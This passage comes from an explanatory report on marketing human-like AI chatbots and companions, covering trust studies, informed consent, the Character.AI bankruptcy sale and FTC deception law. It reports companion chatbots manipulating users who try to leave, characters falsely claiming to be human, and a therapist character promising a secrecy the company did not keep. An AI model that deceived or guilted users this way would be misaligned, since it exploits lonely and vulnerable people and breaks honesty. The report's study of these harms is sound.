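The small overall figure combines two links that point in opposite directions. A mediation analysis splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third thing, called the mediator, and a direct part that remains. With cognitive trust as the mediator, the published coefficients give

total link = direct link + (human-likeness to trust × trust to risk)

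0.084 = 0.154 + (0.218 × −0.320)

People who found the chatbot one point more human-like trusted its competence 0.218 points more, and each extra point of trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in perceived risk of about 0.07 points. But among people who trusted the chatbot's competence equally, those who found it one point more human-like perceived 0.154 points more risk, which is larger than the reduction.

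People who found the chatbot more human-like felt much more affective trust, by 0.401 points. That trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk, but the link became unreliable once the researchers adjusted for financial knowledge. Reani and colleagues suggest that customers may take an emotional tone in finance as a sign of selling rather than careful analysis.

The balance also differed between people who said they knew little about investing and those who said they knew a lot.

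| Change in perceived risk per point of human-likeness | Low financial knowledge | High financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | −0.093 | −0.060 |
| Direct | +0.042 (could be chance) | +0.161 |
| Sum | −0.051 | +0.101 |

Affective trust would add about 0.03 to each sum, leaving the total for people with little knowledge close to zero. People with more knowledge saw more risk in a chatbot they found human-like. This opposite pattern came from the direct link, because cognitive trust went with lower perceived risk in both groups. The detailed results do not support either of two statements in the paper's abstract, that both kinds of trust lower perceived risk and that the indirect effect raises it among knowledgeable people.

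The difference in the direct link was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis (p = 0.049 in one) but not in others (p = 0.20 in another). People rated their own knowledge, so the "high" group may include some who overestimated it. All the factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk.

A mediation analysis cannot by itself prove that human-likeness raises trust and that trust then lowers perceived risk. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's design, but not how human-like people found it or how much they trusted it. Someone who already likes chatbots might find David human-like, trust him and see little risk, without any one of these causing the others. Perceived risk could also affect trust, since a person who thinks the recommended investment is safe may conclude that the adviser is competent. People answered all the questions in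 one session, so the timing doesn't show which came first. Reani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as patterns of association.

A stronger test would change trust directly. Researchers could show some people, chosen at random, evidence that the adviser's past recommendations were sound, keep the adviser's manner the same for everyone, and see whether perceived risk falls. If they also varied the adviser's friendliness, they could learn whether it still affects perceived risk once people know how good the advice is.

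### When human-like machines seem riskier

Other researchers have found that human-like features can make a machine seem more dangerous. In *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?*, Kim and McGill (2011) asked 61 students to write about a time when they had felt either powerful or powerless, then showed them a picture of a slot machine. In one version, three small red bars formed two eyes and a mouth, while in the other the bars were joined in a strip. The instructions and winning combinations were the same in both.

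Students who had recalled feeling powerless rated the game riskier with the face than without it (5.41 against 4.81 on a seven-point scale). Those who had recalled feeling powerful tended to rate it less risky with the face (4.53 against 5.02) and were much more willing to play (4.13 against 2.27). Kim and McGill argue that people treat a machine with a face like a person, so those who feel powerful expect to control it and those who feel powerless expect it to have power over them.

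A second experiment, with 84 students, tested this explanation with a leaflet about skin cancer. One version described cancers as members of a crime family who attack people. Compared with a plain leaflet, it tended to make students who felt powerless see more risk and feel less control over the disease, and students who felt powerful see less risk and feel more control. Each group had only about 15 to 20 students, so the effect sizes are uncertain, and the slot machine in the earlier experiment doesn't talk or give advice as AI products can. But the role of control is worth testing on them. A launch page that emphasizes permissions and approvals, as OpenAI's page for Dots does, could make customers feel safer without changing how often the product makes mistakes.

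In *Risk Perception and Risk Behavior in Response to Service Robot Anthropomorphism*, Aubel, Pikturniene and Joye (2022) asked 293 people to imagine investing money at a bank with the help of a robot. Each person saw one of four pictures: a mechanical robot, a simplified humanoid called Pepper, a very lifelike robot called Erica, or a real human presented as a robot. They then rated four kinds of risk in using the bank separately, on seven-point scales.

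| Risk of using the bank | Mechanical robot | Pepper | Erica | Human presented as a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, such as worry | 3.69 | 3.27 | 3.84 | 3.49 |
| Functional, such as unreliable service | 3.85 | 3.87 | 4.26 | 3.89 |
| Privacy | 3.66 | 3.10 | 3.88 | 3.64 |
| Wasted time | 2.93 | 2.98 | 3.57 | 3.01 |

Only the privacy ratings differed reliably across the four pictures as a whole. People saw the least privacy risk with Pepper and the most with Erica. They also found Erica more unsettling, which fits the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots become disturbing when they look almost but not quite human. But people rated Pepper and Erica as almost equally human-like (2.63 and 2.68), so the experiment can't show that greater human-likeness caused the extra concern. Something else about Erica's appearance may have caused it.

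Aubel and colleagues also gave people choices between safe and risky investments, such as a guaranteed 2.5% return or a 25% chance of a 10% return and otherwise nothing. The robot's appearance did not affect these choices. People can apparently worry more about giving a bank their details without investing more cautiously. An assessor who measured only investment choices would have missed the privacy concern. Measuring only privacy might have led them to predict, wrongly, that customers would invest more cautiously.

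### Why people who know less about AI may welcome it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that the people who fear AI most are not always the least willing to use it. Their seven studies compared knowledge of AI with receptivity, meaning how inclined people are to use it. In all but the comparison of countries, they measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions.

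| Study | Sample | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Favourable views of AI products | Not applicable, but lower in countries with more AI expertise |
| 2 | 234 students | Using AI to write assignments | −0.05 on a 5-point scale |
| 3 | 401 people | Past use of five kinds of AI tool | −0.09 on a 5-point scale |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Preferring AI to a person for 5 tasks | −0.10 on a 7-point scale |
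| 5 | 1,000 people | Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.04 on a 7-point scale |
| 6 | 1,099 people | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | −0.05 on a 7-point scale |
| 7 | 1,006 people | Preferring AI to a person for 10 tasks | −0.12 or +0.08 on a 7-point scale, depending on the task |

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. When AI does something that seems to need human feelings or a sense of humour, people who don't know how it works are more likely to feel awe, which makes it attractive to them. In Study 7, people who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks such as checking facts.

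Study 5 shows why an assessor should measure fear, expected ability and willingness to use AI separately. On seven-point scales, people with five fewer correct answers were on average 0.2 points more receptive to AI and found it 0.65 points more magical. But they also thought it 0.35 points less capable and feared its effect on humanity 0.45 points more. A campaign could therefore attract customers who still fear AI in general.

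Tully and colleagues suggest that companies could appeal to people who know little about AI by "promoting an aura of magic", such as by emphasizing how a product emulates human characteristics. They add that companies should not exploit these customers. The American Marketing Association's summary of the research, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), raises the possibility that such marketing leads people to overestimate what AI can do. That would be a change from what Study 5 found, and the researchers did not test an advert in any of their seven studies. They also did not teach people about AI and then measure their receptivity, so other differences between people who know more and less could explain part of the link between knowledge and receptivity. The evidence for magic as an explanation comes partly from mediation analyses with the same weakness as Reani's,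 though the reversal in Study 7 is harder to explain in other ways.

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the data from Study 3 and found the same overall link, but it was much stronger for image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps than for writing assistants such as ChatGPT. For the first four, the model predicts that 50% of people two standard deviations below average in AI knowledge had never used a given tool, compared with 82% of people two standard deviations above average. For writing assistants, the figures were 27% and 35%, a difference that chance could explain.

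The link for writing assistants became statistically significant with Tully's original set of adjustments, so it may be weak rather than absent. Inouzhe Valdes concludes that Study 3 mainly shows that people who know less about AI try a wider range of AI tools. An assessor should be cautious about applying the result to a chatbot. The reanalysis used the same 401 people, so it does not show whether a new sample would give the same result. It also does not cover the other six studies.

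### Advertising AI as better than humans

Xu, Yue and Ke (2025), in *When AI Praises a Product*, note that little is known about how human-like AI agents used in marketing affect customers' sense of risk. Researchers know somewhat more about adverts that present AI as superior to people. Artisan, a San Francisco start-up, advertised an AI worker called Ava with slogans such as "Stop Hiring Humans". Through both the name and the slogan, Artisan invited people to compare the software with an employee.

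The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarizes four experiments. Presenting AI as better than humans made people more likely to see it as a threat to humanity, which lowered their opinion of the brand and made them more inclined to boycott it. People already anxious about AI reacted most strongly, while those with little anxiety reacted neutrally. The summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much trust a company could expect to lose.

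The feeling that AI threatens human existence may also affect how people respond to companies that do not sell AI. *How AI-induced existential threats affect consumer skepticism toward corporate marketing communications* reports one survey and four experiments in which people who felt this threat became more sceptical of marketing by hotels and travel companies. According to Fortune (2024), research found that people had less emotional trust in products labelled "AI-powered", and less intention to buy them, when they considered the product risky, as with cars.

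The study of "better than human" adverts also found that adding a statement that the AI is not conscious and is superior only at particular tasks reduced the sense of threat. An assessor should still check that such a statement is true of the product. A company selling an agent that does many kinds of work could not honestly call its abilities narrow, even if that reassured customers. The statement also addresses only societal risk, so it doesn't tell customers about the agent's mistakes or what it does with their data.

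### Comparing perceived and actual risk

A risk rating on a seven-point scale can't show whether someone is mistaken. If two groups are told that a chatbot gets 8 in every 100 questions about household bills wrong, and one group rates its risk at 3 on average while the other rates it at 5, both ratings could be reasonable, because people with little money to spare have more to lose from a wrong answer. Likewise, the experiments by Reani, by Aubel, and by Kim and McGill can show who saw more risk, but not whose view was more accurate.

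To find out which users misjudge a chatbot's risk, researchers have to ask for an estimate that can be tested, such as how many answers in 100 will be wrong. Suppose they randomly assign people to see either a friendly advert for the chatbot or a plain one, and tell neither group the actual error rate. People who saw the friendly advert expect 3 wrong answers in 100 on average, and those who saw the plain one expect 15. The friendly advert has lowered perceived risk by 12 percentage points compared with the plain one, but whether it has misled people depends on the actual error rate.

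| Actual wrong answers in 100 | Friendly advert: people expect 3 | Plain advert: people expect 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Too high by 1 | Too high by 13 |
| 8 | Too low by 5 | Too high by 7 |
| 20 | Too low by 17 | Too low by 5 |

If the chatbot gets only 2 in 100 wrong, the friendly advert has made people's expectations more accurate. Seeing less risk is a mistake only when the product is riskier than the user thinks, as it is for the friendly group in the other two rows.

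Even a mistaken belief does harm only if it leads to a worse decision. Suppose a wrong answer costs £50 on average, and checking an answer takes £2 worth of time and always catches the error. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of error × £50 > £2

which means when more than 4 answers in 100 are wrong. At the actual rate of 8 in 100, people who expect 3 will not check, and will lose an average of £4 per question instead of spending £2. People who expect 15 are too pessimistic, but they will make the right choice and check. If the actual rate is 2 in 100, the pessimists spend £2 to avoid an average loss of £1. Too much perceived risk can therefore be costly too, especially if it stops people from using a helpful product altogether.

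The assessor should compare each person's estimate with the actual rate, because an average can hide errors. Suppose a product gives 8 wrong answers in 100. If half of a group expects 1 and the other half expects 15, the average estimate is correct even though each person's estimate is off by 7.

Product risk is harder to check than answer risk. An assessor can ask customers whether a company keeps their recordings and compare their answers with what the company does. Beliefs about dependence are harder to check, because the estimates from Kirk and colleagues' trial are too imprecise to show whether most customers' guesses are wrong. For societal risk, there is no error rate to measure. An assessor can show that a campaign made people less afraid of AI's effect on society, but would need evidence of a false or misleading claim to say that it deceived them.

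## Judging whether users gave informed consent

Customers can know about a product's risks without agreeing to them, and vice versa. Someone who downloads a companion app usually clicks "agree" in the first few minutes, before they have grown attached to the companion or told it any secrets. For most adults, that click is reasonable evidence that they chose to talk to software, but poor evidence that they accepted the risk that they would become attached, that the companion's character would change, or that their conversations would pass to a new owner.

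### Where the conditions come from

In 1947, at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, American judges set out rules for research that became known as the Nuremberg Code. The rules required that a person have the legal capacity to consent, choose freely, understand what the experiment involves and be able to stop it. A California appeal court applied the phrase "informed consent" to medical treatment in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford* (1957). The *Belmont Report* (1979), by a US national commission, grouped the requirements for consent to research under information, comprehension and voluntariness.

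An assessor can judge informed consent by five conditions. Disclosure means the person receives the facts that matter to the decision, and understanding means they grasp those facts. Voluntariness means nobody forces or manipulates them. Capacity means they are able to weigh this particular choice. Freedom to withdraw means they can change their mind later without penalty.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two things that people call "consent": knowingly authorizing something, and completing a procedure that an institution requires, such as signing a form. Clicking "agree" completes the procedure, whether or not the customer has knowingly authorized anything.

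### How high the standard should be

Companies that sell apps normally need only the procedure of consent, and nobody checks what the customer understood. American courts will usually enforce online terms if the company gave reasonable notice of them and the customer did something to signal agreement. There are sensible reasons to require less of app companies than of doctors and researchers. A bad app usually costs its buyer a few dollars and can be deleted, but a patient can't undo an operation. Doctors also have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first, and people who join research take risks partly for the benefit of others.

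Companion products weaken some of these reasons. Deleting an app is harder for users who would miss the character, and a slogan about a companion "who cares" encourages them to trust the product as they would a friend. Phillips goes further in *The Ticker Tape*, a post for Britain's Foundation for Information Policy Research, and calls companion services "a form of non-consensual experimentation on people". Kentucky's attorney general has made a similar allegation against Character.AI.

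Calling a product release an "experiment" makes more sense when the company gives customers different versions and compares their reactions. The term is too broad if it covers every company that releases a product and learns from the results. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that 689,003 users saw. The researchers who published the results treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern. The people in Kirk's and Fang's month-long chatbot trials, by contrast, had agreed to join a study.

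The case against a medical standard of consent is also strong. People grow attached to novels, game characters and pets without signing a consent form. In Kirk's trial, using a friendlier model for a month made no reliable difference to loneliness or depression, so the average risk looks much lower than that of surgery. Users would mostly skip a long form, and a company that questioned lonely people's judgment would insult adults who know what they want.

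Companies should need stronger evidence of consent when more is at stake for the user, just as doctors need more explicit consent for an operation than for a blood test. A company needs little beyond ordinary terms to sell an evening of role-play. If it sells a relationship meant to last for months, stores what customers confide and charges them to continue, it should be able to show that they understood those specific facts.

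### Applying the conditions to a companion

Marta, an imaginary customer, buys a year's subscription to a companion app after a divorce. She knows the companion is software and may assume that this will keep her from missing it. The people in Kirk's trial also knew, yet they were sadder to lose a friendly model than a cold one. She may also expect the character she chose to stay the same, as Replika's users did until Luka changed theirs. Because the conversation seems to involve only her and the character, she may never think about the company that stores it.

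The company could tell Marta how many of its customers become attached, even though it can't tell her whether she will. If it has never measured this, it should say so, because the lack of evidence also matters to her decision.

Loneliness and sadness don't take away Marta's capacity to consent. Someone in a psychotic episode may lack it for a time, and children generally need an adult to consent for them. In 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). But the company adopted its restrictions voluntarily. A coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that a new owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

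A "cancel" button alone doesn't make users free to withdraw. Marta might want to end a conversation, end her subscription or have the company delete her messages, and she may find one of these easy and another impossible. If the company has trained a model on her messages, deleting its copies won't remove what the model learned. She agreed in January, when leaving would have been easy, but by June leaving may feel like a break-up. A company that wants meaningful consent should ask her again after a month or two, when she knows what using the product is like.

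### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Some critics argue that a human-like product can mislead people who know it is a machine. Margot Kaminski, Matthew Rueben and colleagues (2017) raised the problem in *Averting Robot Eyes*, an article on household robots and privacy. A robot might turn its eyes away while its owner undresses but keep recording through another sensor. Averted eyes are a fairly reliable sign that a person isn't watching, so the owner may relax out of habit without believing that the robot is human.

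Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger (2019) develop the idea of "dishonest anthropomorphism" in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*. A designer uses a signal that people have learned to trust in one another, but without the fact it normally indicates, and people then act against their own interests. If this is right, "everyone knows it's a chatbot" is an incomplete defence, because users may know this and still react to the signal as they would if it came from a person.

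The objection would be too broad if it applied to every human-like cue, since even a satnav's polite voice relies on the same habits. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher is fairly relaxed about a robot that seems to have an inner state it lacks, but regards one that hides an ability it does have as a potential betrayal. Narrowing the objection along these lines would make "I missed you" less serious than a false promise of secrecy.

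When consumer groups tested a Character.AI character that posed as a therapist, it promised them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me", according to a court filing quoted by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. A human therapist would have a professional duty to keep what they shared confidential, but the character had no such duty, and the company held a record of the conversation.

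### The reply that users knowingly join a fiction

Defenders can answer that companion products don't deceive users, because users deliberately take part in a fiction. In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), the philosopher Kendall Walton describes novels and films as props in games of make-believe. A reader can cry over a character's death without believing that the character lived. Role-play with an AI character looks even more like a game, since the user helps write it. Repeated reminders that the character is software would spoil the story.

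This answer works well for much of what people do on these services, but it has limits. In November 2026 Phillips asked characters on several of the services whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time traveller answered "Yes, I am" and an imitation of Oscar Wilde said it was "quite human". One character on Nastia said it wasn't quite human, while another said it was "fully flesh and blood". A Nomi character said it was "definitely" human, and one on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human. Pi said plainly that it was an AI.

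These exchanges are too few to show how often characters claim to be human, and some of the claims are harmless. Hardly anyone will think that Wilde, who died in 1900, is answering messages. The "flesh and blood" reply is more troubling because it came from a character whose claim was less obviously false. A fiction is a poor basis for consent if users can't get a straight answer by asking a sincere question. People in a theatre can get one if they ask whether the fire alarm is real, but when Phillips asked the Nomi character whether anyone on the platform was AI, it replied that it couldn't say whether it was an AI or "simply a sophisticated program".

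The reply that users chose a fiction also fails when a statement has consequences outside the story. If a "therapist" character promises to keep a secret, the promise matters because users have typed real secrets, whereas a novel's readers have told its detective nothing. The reply also doesn't apply to people who never chose a fiction, such as those who became attached to GPT-4o while using ChatGPT as an assistant.

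### Manipulation at the moment of leaving

People who knowingly start a game should also be free to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They had a language model play the user and end 200 conversations on each app, then checked the 1,200 replies for six tactics, including guilt, ignoring the goodbye, hinting at something the user would miss and, in role-play, grabbing the user to stop them from leaving.

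| App | Goodbyes that received a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, an app focused on well-being, shows that a companion app can let people leave. The results don't show whether the other companies intended these replies. A model trained on human conversation, or tuned to keep people talking, could produce them without anyone writing them.

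The researchers then ran four experiments with 3,300 American adults. In the main ones, people chatted with an AI companion, said goodbye and randomly received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. People also recognized some of the tactics as manipulative and became more inclined to quit the app.

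A fourteenfold increase in messages after a goodbye may be small in absolute terms, since most people send very few. A rise from 0.25 messages per person to 3.5 would be fourteenfold, for example. Users can still close the app, so these replies are not coercion, but manipulation can make a choice less voluntary even without coercion. Two extra minutes a day add up to about 12 hours a year, which the user had tried to spend on something else. The experiments measured only the end of a single conversation, so they can't show whether such replies keep people subscribed for longer. People who have used a companion for months might find a plea harder to ignore, or might have learned to dismiss it.

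### Who receives the conversations

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it told users that it wanted to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets, which included their conversations.

The office of the US Trustee, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, found that the chatbot's statements about privacy conflicted with the company's privacy policy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chatbot told users who asked about privacy that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". The policy, however, allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The company had updated the policy on July 1, while it was already looking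 for a buyer. The Trustee's office wanted a record of what earlier versions had disclosed and how the company had told users about changes. If the earlier versions lacked the clause on transfers, a person who joined in 2024 and never saw the update did not meaningfully agree to that clause.

On November 16, Character.ai signed a provisional $10 million contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, whose offer would set the minimum for an auction. The contract called for a court order letting Character.ai transfer chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.ai's assurances to the buyer about privacy and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after the sale. Two days later, the Oregon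 Department of Justice announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) that a court-appointed monitor would review the proposed sale of chat data.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general filed an objection to the sale on November 23. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if it had flagged the user. The coalition argued that the buyer could ignore the old privacy policy, refuse deletion requests and resell the data. It also quoted the policy's assurance that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". In October a privacy analyst had told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer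 unless customers agreed to changes. Ordinary users probably didn't understand what the terms allowed, since even experts disagree about it.

On December 2, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to certain intellectual property, along with some of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. The company promised not to transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to Smirks and Pangs. A court hearing on both deals was due on December 7 and 8.

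Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the coalition's main demands, but the company can exclude only the minors it has identified, so it might miss a 15-year-old who gave a false age. The announcement also doesn't explain what happens to messages that a user wrote at 16 and still has in an account at 18, or whether the AI models in the sale were trained on children's chats. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models.

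The company denies that it is selling user data "to a data buyer", because the new owner will run the platform and users will keep their characters and chat histories. This is a fair point, since deleting every conversation would protect privacy but could take away companions that people love, as Luka's update did. The analyst who spoke to Smalley recommended that users at least opt in to the transfer. The new owner could keep each account sealed until its user next logs in and decides whether to opt in. The user should also know who the new owner is. The coalition complained that the contract named no parent company. After the auction, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identified the owner as Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund.

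### Five questions to ask before someone subscribes

Counting clicks on "agree" won't reveal any of these misunderstandings. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network. Almost three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, 93% accepted the terms of service, and 98% missed a clause in those terms that gave up their first-born child as payment. Asking customers what they think they are agreeing to is a better check.

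| Question | A good answer includes | A situation to test it |
|---|---|---|
| What is replying to you? | Software, even when it claims to be human or to have feelings | It says it missed you. What was it doing while you were away? |
| How might you feel after months of use? | Possibly attached, despite knowing it is software | A friend says that only gullible people get attached. Is that right? |
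| What could change without your agreement? | Its personality, memory, features or price, or the whole service | You log in and it seems cold. What might have happened? |
| Who can receive your conversations? | The company, anyone it shares them with and perhaps a future owner | The company goes bankrupt. Where could your chats go? |
| How do you leave, and what remains? | How to stop, cancel and delete, and what the company keeps | You cancel today. What does the company still have tomorrow? |

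The assessor should base the answer key on the company's actual practices, then ask its staff and the chatbot the same questions. If the privacy team says that a buyer could receive the chats but the chatbot says that nobody will, disclosure has already failed, even before customers are tested.

Customers should answer in their own words, as patients do when a nurse asks them to explain a treatment back. The situations help identify people who have only memorized a phrase. Two people should score the answers separately, without knowing which advert each customer saw. Yes-or-no questions would be cheaper, but someone who guessed on all five would have a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

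The share of customers who answer every question correctly is more informative than the average score. If 90% answer each of the five questions correctly and the errors are unrelated, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, will answer all five correctly. The assessor should also report the results for each question, because a customer who understands everything except who receives the chats may still confide something they would have kept private had they known.

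The same test can show whether marketing interferes with understanding if the company randomly shows new customers either a companion advert or a plain one. The company should correct customers' mistakes before taking payment and repeat the test a month later, since someone who understood the product on the first day may see it differently after 30 evenings of conversation.

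## Judging the marketing under consumer and companion-chatbot law

American law on deceptive advertising requires less of companies than informed consent would. It applies only when a company misleads reasonable people about something likely to affect what they buy or do, so a company can leave its customers confused without breaking it. The companion adverts easiest to challenge under this law make checkable claims about health, scientific evidence or privacy. Claims that the software cares are harder to challenge, and the new laws on companion chatbots do little about them because they mostly regulate the chatbot's conversations rather than its advertising.

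### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test. A representation, omission or other practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers, if those consumers are acting reasonably, and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices.

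The FTC first establishes what the advert claims. If the claim is express, the wording is enough to show this. If it is implied, the FTC examines the whole advert and sometimes needs a survey to show how people understood it. It does not have to prove that anybody was deceived. Leaving out a fact is deceptive only when people need that fact to avoid being misled, so a company need not list everything a customer might like to know.

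The FTC judges an advert by its overall message, which lawyers call its net impression. It considers "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", including pictures and sounds. Small print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. A company can break the law by attracting customers with a deceptive advert, even if it tells them the truth before they pay.

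The second step is to ask how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. The FTC's example of an unreasonable reading is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If an advert has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company aims an advert at a particular group, such as people who are terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. An advert aimed at lonely people could therefore be deceptive even if most of the public would not take it seriously.

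The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company intended it, which makes internal documents useful evidence. OpenAI's casting criteria show that it wanted a voice that "inspires trust". But trust is a feeling, so the presumption would matter more if a document showed which facts OpenAI wanted listeners to believe.

An advert can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, an appeals court wrote that it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advert had misled 10% or 15% of the public.

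The main exception is puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The FTC generally doesn't act against puffery or claims about matters of taste. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on its context. One company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, but the FTC disagreed because the phrase made the advert's other exaggerated claims more believable.

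The last step, materiality, is often the easiest. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if it concerns health, safety, cost or how well a product works. Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it in an advert, so an advert can be unlawful even if nobody has proved the claim false.

### Applying the test to three slogans

The slogan "Always here for you" has at least three meanings. If it means that the app answers at any hour, it is a factual claim and probably true. If it means that the app is a loyal friend, a company could reasonably call it puffery. If it means that the companion will still be there next year, it would be false if the company can withdraw the character whenever it likes. That would matter to Marta, who paid for a year in advance. To challenge the slogan, the FTC would probably need a survey showing that a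 significant minority of customers understood it as a promise of permanence.

"Cares about you" is harder to judge. Most viewers of Chen and colleagues' companion video did not take a similar claim at face value. That supports a defence of puffery, though a minority may have believed it. An assessor can measure that minority by comparing the slogan with a plain one. Suppose 22% of people who see "cares about you" agree that the app has feelings about them, against 8% of people who see "answers your messages":

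22% − 8% = 14 percentage points

That difference is within the range the court mentioned in the Firestone case. The assessor would also need evidence that the belief affected people's decisions, for instance that they would pay less for an app they believed had no feelings.

Customers might also take "cares about you" to mean that the company designed the app to act in their interests. This reading is easier to test against the app's behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues recorded manipulative replies to goodbyes on Replika, which was advertised as a companion "who cares", and those replies would be evidence against the slogan if customers read it this way. The FTC would still have to show that reasonable customers understood the slogan as a claim about how the app treats them.

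"Reduces your anxiety" is an express health claim, so the FTC would presume it is material, and calling it puffery would not help the company. The company would need sound evidence that its own app reduces anxiety, ideally from a trial with a comparison group. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendlier models did not reliably reduce anxiety compared with colder ones, so a company can't assume that pleasant conversations improve mental health.

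### The complaint about Replika

In January 2025 three American groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, Replika's maker. They allege that Luka aimed adverts at vulnerable people and promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence. They also object to claims that Replika could teach languages and improve users' finances. According to the groups, Luka misstated scientific research and published testimonials from users who did not exist, adding real people's social media handles to make them look genuine. They say some of the adverts addressed teenagers, although Replika is officially for adults.

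In the rest of the complaint, the groups allege that Replika's human-like design makes users emotionally dependent, and that Luka exploits this to sell subscriptions. Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that they describe a companion sending a blurred "romantic" image that leads to an offer of the premium version when clicked. They also say that companions suggest upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

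The allegation about testimonials is the strongest under the deception test, if the groups can prove it. Whether the customers existed is a question of fact, and people choosing an app care what real customers think. The allegation about dependence is weaker as a deception claim, because users can become dependent on a product that the company has described accurately. It may fit better under the law's separate ban on unfair practices, which covers practices that cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Evidence that the product's design encourages dependence could support that argument even if no advert was false.

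These are still allegations. The groups asked the FTC to investigate but did not sue, and the FTC does not have to act on such requests. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the news service MLex (2026) that he wanted to understand the chatbot market before bringing enforcement cases. This suggests that the complaint, then 17 months old, had not led to a case. Ferguson had also been sceptical of regulating emotional harm before he became chairman. In a 2024 statement on targeted adverts, he warned against creating categories of "permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

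Italy's data protection authority has gone further and made findings against Luka. In 2025, following its emergency order of February 2023, it fined the company €5 million for breaking the European Union's data protection law. It found that Luka had failed to identify a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice, and had no proper age checks even though it said it excluded minors. The findings did not concern Luka's advertising, so they do not establish that "the AI companion who cares" is a deceptive slogan.

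### The FTC's inquiry and its proposal on accuracy

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka was not among them. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop characters and test for harm, particularly to children. It also asked how they use advertising and disclosures to inform users and parents about a chatbot's abilities and risks.

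The inquiry is a study, not a law enforcement investigation, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, but such studies can influence later cases. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if further investigation showed that companies had broken the law. Ferguson expects to publish the report in 2027 and told MLex that it would help the FTC learn what consumers expect from chatbots and then judge whether companies' claims are false. Company records may not be enough to establish what consumers expect, because they show customers' behavior more clearly than their beliefs. A survey with a control group would be better evidence.

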